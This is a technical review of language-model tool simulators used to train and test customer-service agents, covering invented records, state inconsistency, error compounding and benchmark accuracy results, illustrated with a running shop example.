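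A real backend computes the new state from only the old state and the call. StateGen also uses the tool's output, so an invented record can enter the state. Suppose the tool simulator responds to a lookup of W300, an order that doesn't exist, by returning an order for a toaster. If the state manager adds this order to the state, the simulator will treat it as real in every later output. If the manager leaves it out, the state stays correct, but the agent has already seen the order, and the next lookup should return an error. In both cases the false record remains in the training data, because the published algorithm adds the output to the conversation without checking it against the state.

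Khedar and colleagues try to prevent this with a rule they call the backend-is-truth invariant. A fact may enter the state only if it was in the initial records or a tool call with write authority legally created it. This is nearly the definition of support, applied to the state document. The tool simulator must treat that document as its only source of truth. They claim that the rule eliminates the main class of tool hallucinations "by construction".

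That claim is too strong, because the rule is an instruction in the models' prompts and no code enforces it. The prompt requires the simulator to find a transaction if the state shows that it exists, and to return an error if the state shows that it doesn't. But a state document rarely contains an entry for something that does not exist. It has no line about W300, so the simulator must infer from the missing entry that there is no such order. Khedar and colleagues acknowledge that the state manager is "still an LLM, not a database" and may make mistakes in complex updates, such as transactions that affect several records. They are investigating versions that use ordinary program logic for structured operations.

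A short program could enforce at least part of the rule by extracting every order number from an output and rejecting the output if any number is missing from the state document, unless the call was one that creates orders. This would catch the toaster example, but not a wrong price or status on a genuine order unless the program also compared those fields.

StateGen does use code before the conversation starts. Its scenario validator checks the format of each file, whether the customer's facts and the backend's facts refer to the same records, and whether the scenario contains what its purpose requires. A dispute, for instance, must refer to at least one transaction. The validator also flags near-duplicates by computing

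sim(x, y) = 2M / (|x| + |y|),

where M is the total length of the matching passages in two texts and |x| and |y| are their lengths. The threshold is 0.85 for descriptions and 0.90 for goals.

A language model then answers six questions about the scenario, including whether the customer can reach the goal, whether amounts and identifiers agree and whether the final state is plausible. Several models can vote, and at least half must approve. StateGen uses only scenarios that pass both stages without a serious finding. Given the PayPal results on missing records, this is probably its best protection against invented records, because it removes impossible goals before they reach a simulator. However, these checks can't cover every question an agent will ask. A validator that is too strict about matching records will also reject a useful scenario in which Ana gets her order number wrong.

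### What the 9.66 score measures

As evidence that StateGen works, Khedar and colleagues report a mean score of 9.66 out of 10 for tool-call hallucination (higher is better) across 49,331 conversations based on 312 scenarios. This score is direct evidence about the agent but only indirect evidence about the tool simulator, because the judge assesses whether the *agent* invented tool calls, parameters or results. An agent that faithfully reports a toaster order made up by the simulator should get full marks, while one that misreports a refund loses marks even if the simulator works perfectly.

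Even with a better question, the judge would have trouble assessing the simulator because it receives the transcript and the expected final state, but not the initial records or the state document at each step. Ana's expected final state might contain only the cancelled lamp and the refund, so the judge couldn't check whether another order in a tool output was in the shop's initial records.

The mean score of 9.66 also can't be converted into a hallucination rate. The reported standard deviation is 1.15, so the scores are not all bunched just below 10. Both numbers would fit if 92% of conversations scored 10 and the other 8% averaged about 5.8, which would mean nearly 4,000 conversations with a substantial problem. The true distribution may be different.

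Scores were lower in two sets of conversations about customer-relationship software, averaging 8.62 across 12,224 training conversations and 7.93 across 3,143 conversations based on 20 separate test scenarios. If the state manager removed hallucinations by design, and the score measured this, the score should not vary so much with the subject. Khedar and colleagues report no comparison with a version that lacks the state manager, so its contribution to any of these scores is unknown. They also haven't yet calibrated the judge against human ratings, though they plan to collect 1,000 to 2,000.

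The paper's hallucination score correlates only weakly, at about 0.21, with whether the agent achieved the customer's goal, so a developer who keeps only successful conversations will still keep many in which the agent made something up. The problem may well be worse for records that the simulator made up, because an invented order often allows the conversation to succeed.

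## Responses that contradict earlier turns or other runs

A simulated shop can invent an order and then describe it the same way at every lookup. It can also give a genuine order a different status each time the agent checks. The changing status is a contradiction because no database could have produced all of those outputs.

To make this exact, suppose the agent makes calls a₁ to aₙ and receives outputs o₁ to oₙ. The outputs are consistent if there is at least one initial state s₀ for which

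oᵢ = O(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ)  and  sᵢ = T(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ)

at every step i, where O and T follow the real rules of the tools. If no such state exists, the outputs contradict each other. When several rollouts start from the same scenario, a single s₀ has to fit all of them, so each rollout can be consistent on its own while the group is not.

Sometimes a tool response differs from an earlier one because the state changed between the two calls. A warehouse might ship Ana's lamp while she is typing, and in τ²-Bench the customer's own tools can change the state between two of the agent's calls. A developer who checks for contradictions has to count such events as writes to the state.

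The table shows six kinds of contradiction in Ana's shop. Its examples use one more tool, get_gift_card, which returns a card's balance. Ana's card number is G1.

| Kind | Example | How a developer could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored write | cancel_order confirms that W100 is cancelled, and a later get_order shows it as pending | Compare each read with the last write to the same record |
| Unstable read | Two lookups of W200 return "delivered" and then "pending", with no write between them | Compare the two outputs |
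| Broken link | W100 lists G1 as its payment card, but get_gift_card finds no card G1 | Look up every identifier that a record contains |
| Broken sum | A $60 refund raises the card's balance from $0 to $45 | Recalculate the balance |
| Missing side effect | W100 is cancelled and the output confirms a refund, but the card still holds $0 | Compare the changes with the tool's code |
| Variation between rollouts | W200 is delivered in one rollout and pending in another, after the same calls | Compare rollouts of the same scenario |

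Missing side effects are hard to identify from the outputs alone. If Ana's shop paid refunds overnight, a balance of $0 just after the cancellation would be correct, and only the code or a written rule can show whether it does. The fields of a single output can also conflict, for example when an order contains one $60 lamp but totals $45. Liu and colleagues call this logical inconsistency.

One tool's side effect may determine whether another tool works. *TOOLSANDBOX* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of everyday phone tasks with 34 tools, 44% of which inspect, change or depend on a stored state. Sending a message fails while cellular service is off, and the agent can't turn the service on while the phone is in low-battery mode. The agent learns of each obstacle only from an error.

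Because those tools run as code, the errors appear whenever the settings require them. A language model in their place would have to account for the low-battery setting even when responding to a call about something else. If its response did not reflect the setting, the phone would send a message despite having no service, and the agent would have no reason to look for the cause.

### How one wrong output leads to others

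A history-based simulator has to infer the current state from a transcript that includes its own mistakes.

Suppose the agent looks up Ana's lamp order, W100, cancels it and looks it up again, and the simulator wrongly returns "pending" the second time. The transcript now shows the order as pending, cancelled and pending again. To handle writes, a simulator needs something like a rule that the latest status counts, but here that rule makes it keep treating the order as pending. If the agent tries to cancel again, cancel_order will probably succeed, and Ana will be refunded twice, leaving $120 on her gift card for a $60 lamp.

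A better rule would allow only write operations to change a status. Since get_order is a read, its output could not override the cancellation, and the next lookup would return "cancelled" again. However, the model has to identify which tools are writes and apply the rule at every call, and putting the rule in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it.

Researchers use the term "state drift" for a gradual departure from the state that earlier calls imply. Liu and colleagues apply it to earlier changes that silently disappear because the simulator has no lasting memory. Drift can also occur even if every earlier output was correct. For example, the output of cancel_order shows Ana's refund but not her new balance. When the agent asks for the balance several turns later, the simulator must find the opening amount, add each refund and subtract each purchase. Every further write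 adds a term that the simulator can leave out.

### What 98% accuracy per step would mean

Suppose a simulator gets each output right with probability p and its errors are independent. The probability that all n outputs in a conversation are correct is then pⁿ. With p = 0.98,

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82  and  0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55.

If a simulator were accurate on 98% of steps, a figure assumed here for illustration, about 82% of conversations would be free of errors after 10 steps and 55% after 30. Lu and colleagues count an average of 4.48 tool calls per conversation in τ-bench, and five calls at 98% accuracy would leave 90% of conversations without an error. To keep 95% of 30-step conversations free of errors, the simulator would need to be about 99.8% accurate per step.

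Errors in a history-based simulator aren't independent, since one mistake makes others more likely. But a conversation stops being error-free at its first mistake, so the formula for the share of error-free conversations needs only the accuracy at steps where everything before was correct. Later mistakes make a conversation worse but don't change that share.

The formula's reliability depends on how a developer measures the 98%. If it is an average over all steps, it includes steps that follow a mistake, where accuracy is lower. Accuracy after a clean history must then be higher than 98%, so the formula is too pessimistic. If the 98% comes from a test that supplies the true state before every call, the formula may be too optimistic, because the simulator must also reconstruct the state in a real conversation and may do worse there.

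The assumption fails most seriously when errors cluster in certain conversations. Suppose 80% of scenarios involve only simple lookups, which the simulator always gets right, while the other 20% involve complicated refunds, where it is right 90% of the time at each step. The average is still 98%. But after 30 steps, the share of error-free conversations is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.81,

not 0.55. This looks better, but the errors now fall almost entirely on the scenarios with refunds. Of those conversations, only about 4% would be free of errors, and they are probably the ones a developer most wants for teaching an agent the refund rules.

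Variation in accuracy within a conversation has much less effect. If accuracy is 99% for the first ten steps and 97.5% for the next twenty, the average is again 98%, and the share of clean conversations is about 55%, the same as in the simple calculation. A developer would therefore learn more from separate error rates for each type of scenario than from a more precise overall average.

Scores for whole conversations are a poor substitute for those rates. In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, Qwen3-8B generated 100 trajectories with tools that change a state, and a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rated them from 1 to 5. The averages were 4.72 for internal consistency and 4.82 for tool simulation. An average of 4.72 could mean that 28 conversations scored 4 and the rest 5, or that seven scored 1 and the rest 5. The second case would be much more serious. The rating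 also depends on the judge noticing contradictions between distant turns, which is similar to what the simulator itself has to do.

### Why variation between rollouts disturbs reinforcement learning

When a developer collects conversations for supervised fine-tuning, two trajectories can describe different shops without harm if each is internally consistent. Reinforcement learning with GRPO is more sensitive to contradictions between runs because it compares attempts at the same task and attributes any difference in reward to the agent's actions.

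The size of the comparison enters training through the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action turned out than the average attempt. In GRPO, the advantage is the score (R − μ) / σ. For an action a in a situation s, the update to the model is proportional to

g = ∇ log π(a | s) · Â,

where π(a | s) is the probability that the model chooses a, the gradient ∇ log π(a | s) is the change to the model's parameters that raises this probability fastest, and  is the advantage. A positive  makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

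*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* points out that differences in a tool's output between rollouts can carry through to the end and change the reward. The same action then receives different advantages in different rollouts, and g can vary in size or change sign.

Suppose that in Ana's task the judge uses a rubric that assumes the kettle is delivered and gives a reward of 0 if the agent cancels it. The simulator's prompt doesn't contain the kettle's status. The agent handles the lamp correctly in all eight attempts. In four of them it looks up the kettle and acts on the output. In the other four it skips the lookup, guesses that the shop has already delivered the kettle, and tells Ana so.

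With a real database, all eight attempts would earn 1, and the comparison would favour neither behaviour. Suppose the simulator instead returns "delivered" in two of the four lookups and "pending" in the other two. When the agent sees "pending", it follows the policy, cancels the kettle with Ana's consent and earns 0. Six of the eight attempts succeed, so μ is 0.75 and σ is about 0.43. Each success has an advantage of about +0.58, and each failure about −1.73.

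The same lookup has therefore received an advantage of +0.58 twice and −1.73 twice. Its four advantages add up to −2.3, while those of the guess add up to +2.3, so training makes the agent less likely to look up the order and more likely to guess, although looking it up is right in a real shop.

More rollouts would not solve this, because only an agent that makes the lookup can receive a false status. The simulator's errors therefore lower the average reward for looking things up, and a larger sample estimates that lower average more precisely. If the errors affected both behaviours equally, they would average out over more rollouts. The standard error of an average reward falls with the square root of the number of attempts, so four times as many rollouts would halve the noise.

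Varying the records can still be useful for training. A developer might want an agent to see both delivered and pending kettle orders. The developer could do this safely by choosing a status before each group of rollouts begins, keeping it for the whole group and adjusting the expected result to match. Rollouts within a group could then be compared fairly, and the agent would see both cases over the course of training.

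### SynthAgent's map of past responses

SynthAgent, the training system in *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, tries to keep outputs consistent by storing each tool call and its arguments with the simulator's response. For every new valid call, the simulator looks for a stored call with the same meaning. If it finds one, it gives a response consistent with the stored one. Otherwise, it writes a new response and stores it with the call.

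All rollouts of a task use the same map. If the first lookup of Ana's kettle returns "delivered", the other rollouts should receive "delivered" too. The language model matches arguments by meaning, so it can treat "W200" and "order W200" as the same. A program that compared the exact text would return stored responses more reliably but would miss such variants.

The whole map is small enough to fit in the simulator's prompt. Each of the 15,096 tasks has its own set of tools, 4.1 on average, so tasks don't need to share entries. With 16 rollouts of ten calls each, a map could hold at most 160 entries, but the average after training was 30.1. If each rollout made ten calls, about four in five calls repeated an earlier one, which suggests that the map has many chances to prevent variation.

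The paper claims that the map significantly improves the stability of training, but none of its experiments compares training with and without the map, so the map's effect is uncertain. One experiment removed the synthetic tool tasks, and another removed the step that hides details from the agent so that it has to ask the customer. Others varied the size of the simulator and the number of example solutions used for the reward rubrics. A separate stability test scored the same trajectories six times, which measures the consistency of the judge, not of the tools.

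In one paper's comparison on 5,000 tasks, Qwen3-235B gave no better results as a simulator than a model with 30 billion parameters. The paper concludes that simulating tools mostly involves formatting answers and matching calls by meaning. That may be true when tools only return information, but it seems less likely for a shop, where the simulator has to keep track of several balances and statuses.

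### What happens to the map after a write

A map that uses only the tool and its arguments keeps repeated reads consistent, but like the cache in StableToolBench, it doesn't reflect earlier writes. It still returns "pending" for W100 after the agent has cancelled the lamp.

The shared map can also carry a change from one rollout into another. Suppose the agent in one rollout cancels the lamp order without looking it up first, and then checks it. The map now stores "cancelled" as the response to get_order(W100). If the agent in another rollout begins by looking up the order, it receives "cancelled", even though nobody has cancelled anything in that rollout and the customer is still asking for the cancellation.

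*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* has no rule for either case. Because a language model does the matching, it might detect a cancellation and write a new response. But the entries, as the paper defines them, don't record their time, order or rollout, so the model can't determine from the map alone whether a cancellation came before or after a lookup, or whether it happened in the current rollout.

The problem would not arise in the example task that the paper prints in full, in which the agent must produce a family newsletter. The task's five tools transcribe a recording, find a quotation, describe a picture, format the newsletter and generate audio. Each tool's response depends only on its arguments, so a repeated call should return the same response. The problem could arise in another example, where an online shop's checkout service is failing and the agent is expected to check the logs, verify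 the database and undo a recent update. If the agent verified the database again after the repair, it would receive the old result and might conclude that the repair had failed. Stale entries evidently did not ruin training as a whole, since the trained models improved on τ²-Bench, but the paper doesn't show how often they occurred.

Kumar, Kataria and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem with real tools in *TVCACHE*. They wanted to reuse tool outputs because waiting for tools took between 7% and 43% of rollout time on average in three training setups. In their example, an agent prints a file, changes it and prints it again. A cache that compares only tools and arguments returns the old version.

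One solution is a cache that stores the call sequences from earlier rollouts as a tree and returns a stored output only if every call so far matches. If only the beginning matches, it runs the remaining calls in a copy of the environment saved at that point, or runs the entire sequence in a new environment if no copy exists. Up to 70% of calls matched, and training rewards did not fall.

With this method, the lookups of Ana's lamp before and after the cancellation would have separate entries. However, a simulator could not use the method unchanged. When Kumar and colleagues' cache has no match, the program runs the real tool and gets the right output, which only takes extra time. A simulator without a match has to generate a new output, which may contradict an earlier one. For example, if one rollout looks up the lamp and then the kettle, while another starts with the kettle, the sequences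 differ, and the simulator could give the kettle two different statuses.

Developers can avoid this case by marking get_order as a read, since the cache can skip calls that don't change the state. For a real tool this only saves time, but a simulator would need it to keep its outputs consistent. Even then, every sequence after the lamp's cancellation is new. The simulator has to generate the kettle's record again, although the cancellation didn't affect it, and may copy it incorrectly from an earlier entry. To reuse that record safely, the developer needs to know which records each write changes. With that knowledge, it is more natural to store the state itself, as StateGen's state manager does.

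### Shared call history in Strands Agents

A chronological list of calls gives the simulator the order of events, which SynthAgent's map lacks. Strands Agents' *Tool Simulation*, the documentation for part of a software toolkit for building agents, describes a simulator that uses such a list. Developers use this simulator to test agents, not to train them. The list records each call's tool, arguments, simulated response and time. With every new call, the simulator receives the list and a plain-language description of the initial state.

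Tools have separate call histories unless the developer gives them the same state label. Without a shared label in Ana's shop, cancel_order could confirm the cancellation, but the prompt for get_order would contain no record of it, so get_order would most likely still return the lamp order as pending. To address inconsistent responses, the documentation recommends sharing state between related tools and describing the initial state.

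*ToolSimulator*, a Strands Agents article introducing the feature, says that a change made by one tool is immediately visible to the next call of another. The change does appear in the prompt, but the stored "state" contains only the initial description and the list of calls. No program updates Ana's balance, so the simulator has to calculate it from the list. The article also recommends inspecting the state before and after a test to confirm the expected changes. A developer who does so will find a simulated response reporting a $60 refund, but no updated balance. Neither page gives an error rate.

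The initial description may not contain individual records. Strands Agents suggests that developers who have a real table can fill the description with summary statistics, so that the simulated data looks realistic without revealing anyone's details. For Ana's shop, such statistics would make a $60 lamp price plausible but would not specify whether W100 is pending, so the simulator would have to invent a status at the first lookup and copy it from then on.

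By default, the list holds 20 calls per state label, and each new call beyond that removes the oldest. If the agent cancels the lamp in its third call, the cancellation is missing from the prompt from the 24th call onwards. The initial description stays in every prompt, so the simulator still receives "W100 is pending" without the record of the cancellation. Most customer-service conversations are too short for this to happen, and developers can raise the limit.

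A longer list doesn't make results consistent across separate tests. If two tests start with new simulators and no description of the kettle, the kettle may be delivered in one and pending in the other. If both tests use the same simulator, the list carries over to the second test unless the developer clears it. The documentation's example runs two tests of a heating system in a row on the same simulator without clearing the list. If a developer tested Ana's request twice in this way, the second test could begin with the lamp already cancelled.

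## How accurately language models predict tool results

To measure how often a simulator is wrong, a developer needs the correct results, which a pipeline without a backend doesn't provide. Liu and colleagues obtained them for EnvSimBench by running real code. They took 191 tool environments from EnvScaler, which generates environments as working programs, and had GPT-4o-mini act as the agent for up to 30 steps in each. A program recorded each call, its output, and the state before and after. The researchers selected 400 of these calls, from 167 environments in fields such as fund management and mobile authentication.

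The model under test receives the complete state, the call and the tool's code, and predicts the output text and the changes to the state. Of the 400 calls, 20 return an error, 80 succeed without changing anything and 300 change between 1 and 12 items. Half of the 400 calls make three to six changes, which is also the most common range in the source environments.

### Feedback Match and Config Match

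The benchmark has two yes-or-no scores. Feedback Match is 1 if the predicted output matches the real one character for character. Config Match is 1 if applying the predicted changes to the old state gives exactly the real new state. A program computes both scores without using a language model as a judge.

Suppose the agent cancels Ana's lamp order. The shop's code returns "W100 cancelled, $60 refunded to G1", sets the order's status to cancelled and raises the gift card's balance to $60. A simulator that writes exactly this text but lists only the status change scores 1 on Feedback Match and 0 on Config Match. If it lists both changes but writes "Order W100 is cancelled and $60 is back on G1", it scores 0 on Feedback Match and 1 on Config Match. The different wording would hardly matter to Ana, but the missing balance change leaves her gift card empty.

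Formatting has a large effect on Feedback Match. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 often returned the message without the structured format around it and matched only 25.5% and 33.0% of outputs. GLM-5 matched 80.5%, although its state predictions were about as accurate as MiniMax's. Liu and colleagues therefore compare models mainly by Config Match.

### Accuracy falls with the number of changes

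Seven general-purpose models, tested with reasoning mode switched off, scored between 97% and 100% on Config Match for calls that changed nothing. Their scores on calls that changed the state ranged from 10.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 23.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. The overall scores were higher, at 32.5% to 42.3%, because a quarter of the calls leave the state unchanged, so a simulator that always predicted "no change" would score 25%.

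The revised paper adds a larger test with 100 calls for each number of changes from 0 to 12. The table gives the lowest and highest Config Match among the seven models in each test. The last figure in the final column comes from averaging each model's results over six groups of equal size.

| Changes per call | Calls in the original test | Config Match, original test | Config Match, larger test |
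|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 99–100% | 98–100% |
| 1 | 25 | 36–72% | 53–81% |
| 2 | 25 | 8–28% | 22–39% |
| 3 | 50 | 24–36% | 0–30% |
| 4 | 50 | 6–30% | 11–19% |
| 5 | 50 | 0–4% | 1–6% |
| 6 | 50 | 0–8% | 3–9% |
| 7–12 | 50 | 4–28% | 1–9% |

Liu and colleagues call this pattern a "state-change cliff", with a collapse at about five changes. In the larger test, however, accuracy already falls steeply at the second change. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, predicted the state correctly in 81% of calls with one change, 39% with two and 5% with five. If every change were equally hard and errors were independent, accuracy would be 0.81² ≈ 66% for two changes and 0.81⁵ ≈ 35% for five. The measured accuracy is lower, so the additional changes must be harder to predict than a single change.

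One likely reason is that the extra changes are often side effects that aren't specified in the call. In one sample, returning a piece of equipment updates four fields and adds a log record. GPT-5.4 predicted all four fields but made up an identifier for the log record. Most of the other models left the record out, and four of them gave the equipment the same plausible status, which doesn't appear in the code. When models failed on calls that made three or more changes, including added items, they omitted added items in 68% to 79% of cases.

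The number of changes a call makes is only a rough measure of its difficulty. In the original test, four models' accuracy recovered to between 31% and 50% on calls with seven changes. Liu and colleagues inspected the 15 calls with seven or more changes that at least one model got right, and all of them repeated a simple pattern. One call blocked ten consecutive dates in a property's calendar, so the model only had to continue a list. A cancellation that updates an order, a gift card, a stock count and an audit log would probably be harder, although it makes only four changes.

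For calls that change nothing, such as lookups, the near-perfect Config Match score shows only that the models predicted the state would stay the same. It doesn't measure whether the returned record is right. Feedback Match, which compares the output with the real text, ranged from 65% to about 84% on the 80 successful calls of this kind, even though the models had the entire state in the prompt. Some of the mismatches are only formatting differences, but the paper doesn't report how many. Ana's agent makes two lookups and only one write, so lookup errors could affect customer-service data even if the simulator handled every write correctly.

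### Correct outputs that hide a wrong state

When DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted the wrong state for calls with three or more changes, their output text was still correct in 50% to 64% of cases. The paper's breakdown by number of changes implies a higher share. For calls with three to six changes, it works out at 61% for Gemini, 70% for GPT-5.4, 75% for DeepSeek and 79% for GLM-5.

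In Ana's shop, such a simulator reports the cancellation and the $60 refund but leaves her balance at $0 in the stored state. Neither the agent nor anyone reading the transcript would have reason to suspect an error. If the conversation ends there, the trajectory is still a good example of how to handle the request. The error matters if a later call reads the balance, or if a developer uses the stored state for a final-state check, which would then fail an agent that did everything right.

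Liu and colleagues say that these errors corrupt the state without affecting the agent's reward. This is true when the reward is based on the visible conversation, but not when it is based on the simulated state. Their benchmark tests only single calls, so it measures how often such errors arise but not how much harm they later cause.

In the larger test, DeepSeek-V3.2 matched every output but none of the states on the 100 calls with three changes. It had predicted 24% of such states correctly in the original test, so the zero may be partly due to which calls the larger test happened to include.

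The paper also suggests that models with formatting errors might be safer simulators, because their mistakes are easier to notice. This argument is unconvincing for a pipeline without a backend, which has no correct output to compare with. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also dropped the outer wrapper when its state prediction was right, so a missing wrapper wouldn't identify the wrong states.

### How much the test overstates the errors

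Some of the required values are impossible to predict. If the code stores the time at which it runs, the model has to guess it, because the time appears in neither the state nor the call. For six of the models, clock times and other values generated during execution appear in 23% to 28% of the failures on calls with three or more changes. Excluding those failures would leave most of the errors and raise the six models' accuracy on calls with this many changes from 8–19% to 10–25%.

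These values may explain part of the particularly sharp drop at five changes, but the paper doesn't break them down by number of changes. All seven models failed one call with five changes, which checks a one-time password and stores the time of the check. Qwen3.5-397B identified all five fields but predicted a time 34 seconds off, so it would have passed if the prompt had included the clock time. The other six models also got at least one other field wrong.

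Reasoning mode made little difference to how accurately most models predicted states. With reasoning on, Config Match on calls that change the state ranged from 19.0% to 24.7%. DeepSeek improved from 10.0% to 19.0%, while each of the other models changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. Reasoning helped more with the output text. For example, Claude's overall Feedback Match rose from 25.5% to 65.3%.

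Small samples are a problem mainly in the original test, where some groups with many changes contain only four to six calls. With four calls, a single answer moves the score by 25 points. Sample size is much less of a concern in the larger test, where Gemini's score of 5% at five changes has a 95% confidence interval of 1.8% to 10.2%, far below its interval of 72% to 88% at one change. These intervals account only for the choice of calls, not for how much a model's answers vary between repeated tests.

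Config Match is also all-or-nothing, so one wrong character in a log entry counts as much as a missing refund. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026), a paper on text-based simulators, argues that exact matching and similar measures don't show whether an agent would make the same decision in the predicted state as in the real one. A missing log entry probably wouldn't change how the agent treats Ana, but a wrong balance could. So an accuracy of 10% to 23% doesn't mean that all the remaining calls would mislead an agent.

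In other respects the test is easier than real simulation. EnvSimBench gives the model the true state and the tool's code, so the model avoids state drift and does not have to guess the tool's rules. The benchmark therefore measures only the errors that remain once a developer has solved those two problems.

### A small model trained as a simulator

Liu and colleagues also trained a specialised simulator from Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters. The training set had 6,230 calls: 1,000 that failed, 1,000 that succeeded without changing anything, 2,000 that made one or two changes and 2,230 that made more. None came from the benchmark's 167 environments. Training raised Config Match from 29.5% to 45.3% and Feedback Match from 27.0% to 79.5%. The best general-purpose model scored 42.3% on Config Match.

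The small trained model's three-point lead amounts to 12 calls out of 400, and it shrinks to seven calls when Qwen3.5-397B runs with reasoning on. It is therefore safer to say that a small trained model can perform about as well as much larger ones than that it beats them. Its advantage comes from calls with one to four changes, where it scored 80%, 36%, 44% and 40% respectively. It scored 2% on calls with five changes, and with seven or more it did worse than six of the seven larger models.

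A version trained only on calls that changed the state had the highest Config Match, 47.5%. But it got none of the outputs right on the 100 benchmark calls that failed or changed nothing, because it had learned to write success messages. If the agent tried to cancel Ana's delivered kettle, this simulator would probably leave the order unchanged but report success. The agent would then tell Ana that she was getting $45 back. This is why the developers preferred the mixed training set, despite its lower Config Match.

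Larger models and written reasoning did not reliably make up for a lack of suitable data. Among untrained Qwen3.5 models, Feedback Match, which measures outputs, rose from 2.3% with 4 billion parameters to 62.8% with 27 billion, while Config Match, which measures states, fell from 35.0% to 29.5%. Adding reasoning steps to a smaller training set of 5,000 calls lowered Config Match from 35.0% to 30.3%.

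To test practical use, Liu and colleagues replaced a group of large models in EnvScaler's pipeline with the small specialised model. The pipeline keeps a generated environment only if its pass accuracy is at least 0.85. With the small model, 204 environments passed instead of 191, an increase of 6.8%, and the researchers report that costs fell by more than 90%. They acknowledge that the test is partly circular, because the quality filter draws on the same kind of data as the model's training. The higher count also doesn't show that the 13 additional environments are good, since a less reliable filter could also pass more.

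### Other measurements

In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on 2,954 state transitions, including some in which nothing changed, from 31 text games about everyday and scientific tasks. The model received the true state and, in most conditions, the game's rules. At best, it correctly predicted 59.9% of the transitions in which something changed. It was better at predicting the direct result of an action, such as a tap turning on (up to 77.1%), than what the environment then did by itself, such as filling the cup below (up to 49.7%). Errors were concentrated in values that required arithmetic, common sense or scientific knowledge.

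Four of the researchers made the same kind of prediction on five games chosen because GPT-4 had done badly on them. They averaged 80% accuracy, against 49% for the model, but the gap would probably be smaller on other games. Wang and colleagues also calculate that at 59.9% accuracy per step, less than 1% of ten-step simulations would be free of errors. This calculation assumes that every step changes something. Comparing these results with those from EnvSimBench can't show whether models have improved since, because the games and EnvSimBench's tool environments differ in difficulty.

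A newer test gives partial credit. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *World Agent*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, predict how six simulated worlds would develop. A program computed the correct result. The score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of predicted changes that are right and R is the share of actual changes that the model predicted. A change counts only if both the field and its new value are correct. If a simulator predicts the lamp's cancellation but not Ana's refund, P is 1, R is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.67, while Config Match would be 0.

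The models' F1 scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.72 when the prompt included the rules, and from 0.03 to 0.15 when it included only general descriptions. With only the descriptions, the models still often recognised which rules would apply (F1 of 0.28 to 0.50) but not what values would result. This suggests that a tool simulator without source code may correctly predict that a refund changes a balance but get the amount wrong.

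Errors also grew over the course of a prediction unless the models received corrections. Without detailed rules, F1 fell from 0.27 at the start to 0.04 at the end. In a variant where the models chose actions and the program returned the true changes after each one, F1 fell only from 0.43 to 0.39. A simulator without a backend receives no such corrections, so the first result is more relevant to it. But the benchmark has only six worlds, some models' results come from a single round, and the worlds contain processes that run by themselves, which are rare in a shop. Chen and colleagues' scores are therefore more useful for comparing these conditions than for estimating an error rate in customer service.

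*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the Qwen team at Alibaba, tests something closer to a history-based simulator. Models receive the starting conditions and the conversation so far, but no updated state, and predict the next output in one of seven kinds of environment. For calls to software tools, the best of 16 models scored 70.1 out of 100. The score is based on a language model's ratings, not the percentage of correct answers. That model compares each prediction with the real output and rates its format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. Across the whole benchmark, factual accuracy scored lowest of the five.

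The judge reasonably accepts any plausible clock time, but it is similarly lenient about content that existed before the conversation. Under that rule, a wrong status for the kettle in Ana's shop could pass. Separate, stricter checks run by a program test whether the simulator follows explicit instructions, reproduces errors and keeps later outputs consistent with earlier writes. On software tools, GPT-5.4 passed 82.9% of these checks and the weakest model passed 49.5%. Each prediction starts from a history of real outputs, so even these results don't measure the effect of the simulator's own earlier mistakes.

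Specialised training had mixed results here too. It raised the smaller Qwen model's rating on software tools from 57.9 to 64.8 but left the larger model's at about 68. The larger model did improve on the checks done by a program, from 67.3% to 72.4%.

Ratings by a language model can give a very different impression from exact comparisons. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* used Qwen3-8B to simulate tools from EnvScaler, and a language model rated them 4.82 out of 5 on average. EnvSimBench also takes its environments from EnvScaler, but there seven much larger models predicted at most 23% of changed states exactly. The tasks and calls differ, so the two figures don't directly contradict each other, but part of the gap may come from state errors that don't show in the conversation.

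### What is known about customer service

No published test appears to compare simulated tool results with a customer-service database field by field. Neither the manual check by Castellani and colleagues nor PayPal's hallucination rate shows how often a simulator would return the same order, balance or refund as working code.

*Gecko* (2026) is a simulated environment in which an agent rehearses its tool calls before making them for real. Its developers had an opportunity to measure how accurately a language model predicts tool results when they tested it on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-Bench. They simulated only the tools that write data and ran the read-only tools, about half of all the tools, on the benchmark's real databases. The first lookup of an order is therefore accurate. After a simulated cancellation, however, the real database still contains the old status, so a later lookup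 is accurate only if the system also applies the simulated change.

A developer could get the missing measurement from the same benchmark by sending every call to both the benchmark's code and a simulator and comparing the results. Running the simulator twice, once with the true state before each call and once with only its own transcript, would also separate mistakes on single calls from those that build up during a conversation.

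## What a successful tool call proves

When developers have no correct tool results to compare against, they often keep only the finished trajectories in which every tool call succeeded. How much a successful call proves depends on what could have made it fail. The table lists six checks, roughly from weakest to strongest, and gives a mistake in Ana's shop that each one misses.

| Check | What it requires | A mistake it misses |
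|---|---|---|
| Parsing | The call is valid JSON | The agent calls refund_order, which the shop doesn't have |
| Schema | The tool exists, and the arguments have the right names and types | The agent cancels the delivered kettle, W200 |
| Execution | The call runs without an error | The lamp's refund goes to Ana's credit card |
| Replay | The same calls from the same initial state return the recorded outputs | The same refund, because the code accepts it every time |
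| Final state | The database ends up as the task requires | The agent cancels the lamp before Ana agrees |
| Policy | Every step follows the company's rules | The agent follows the rules but confuses Ana |

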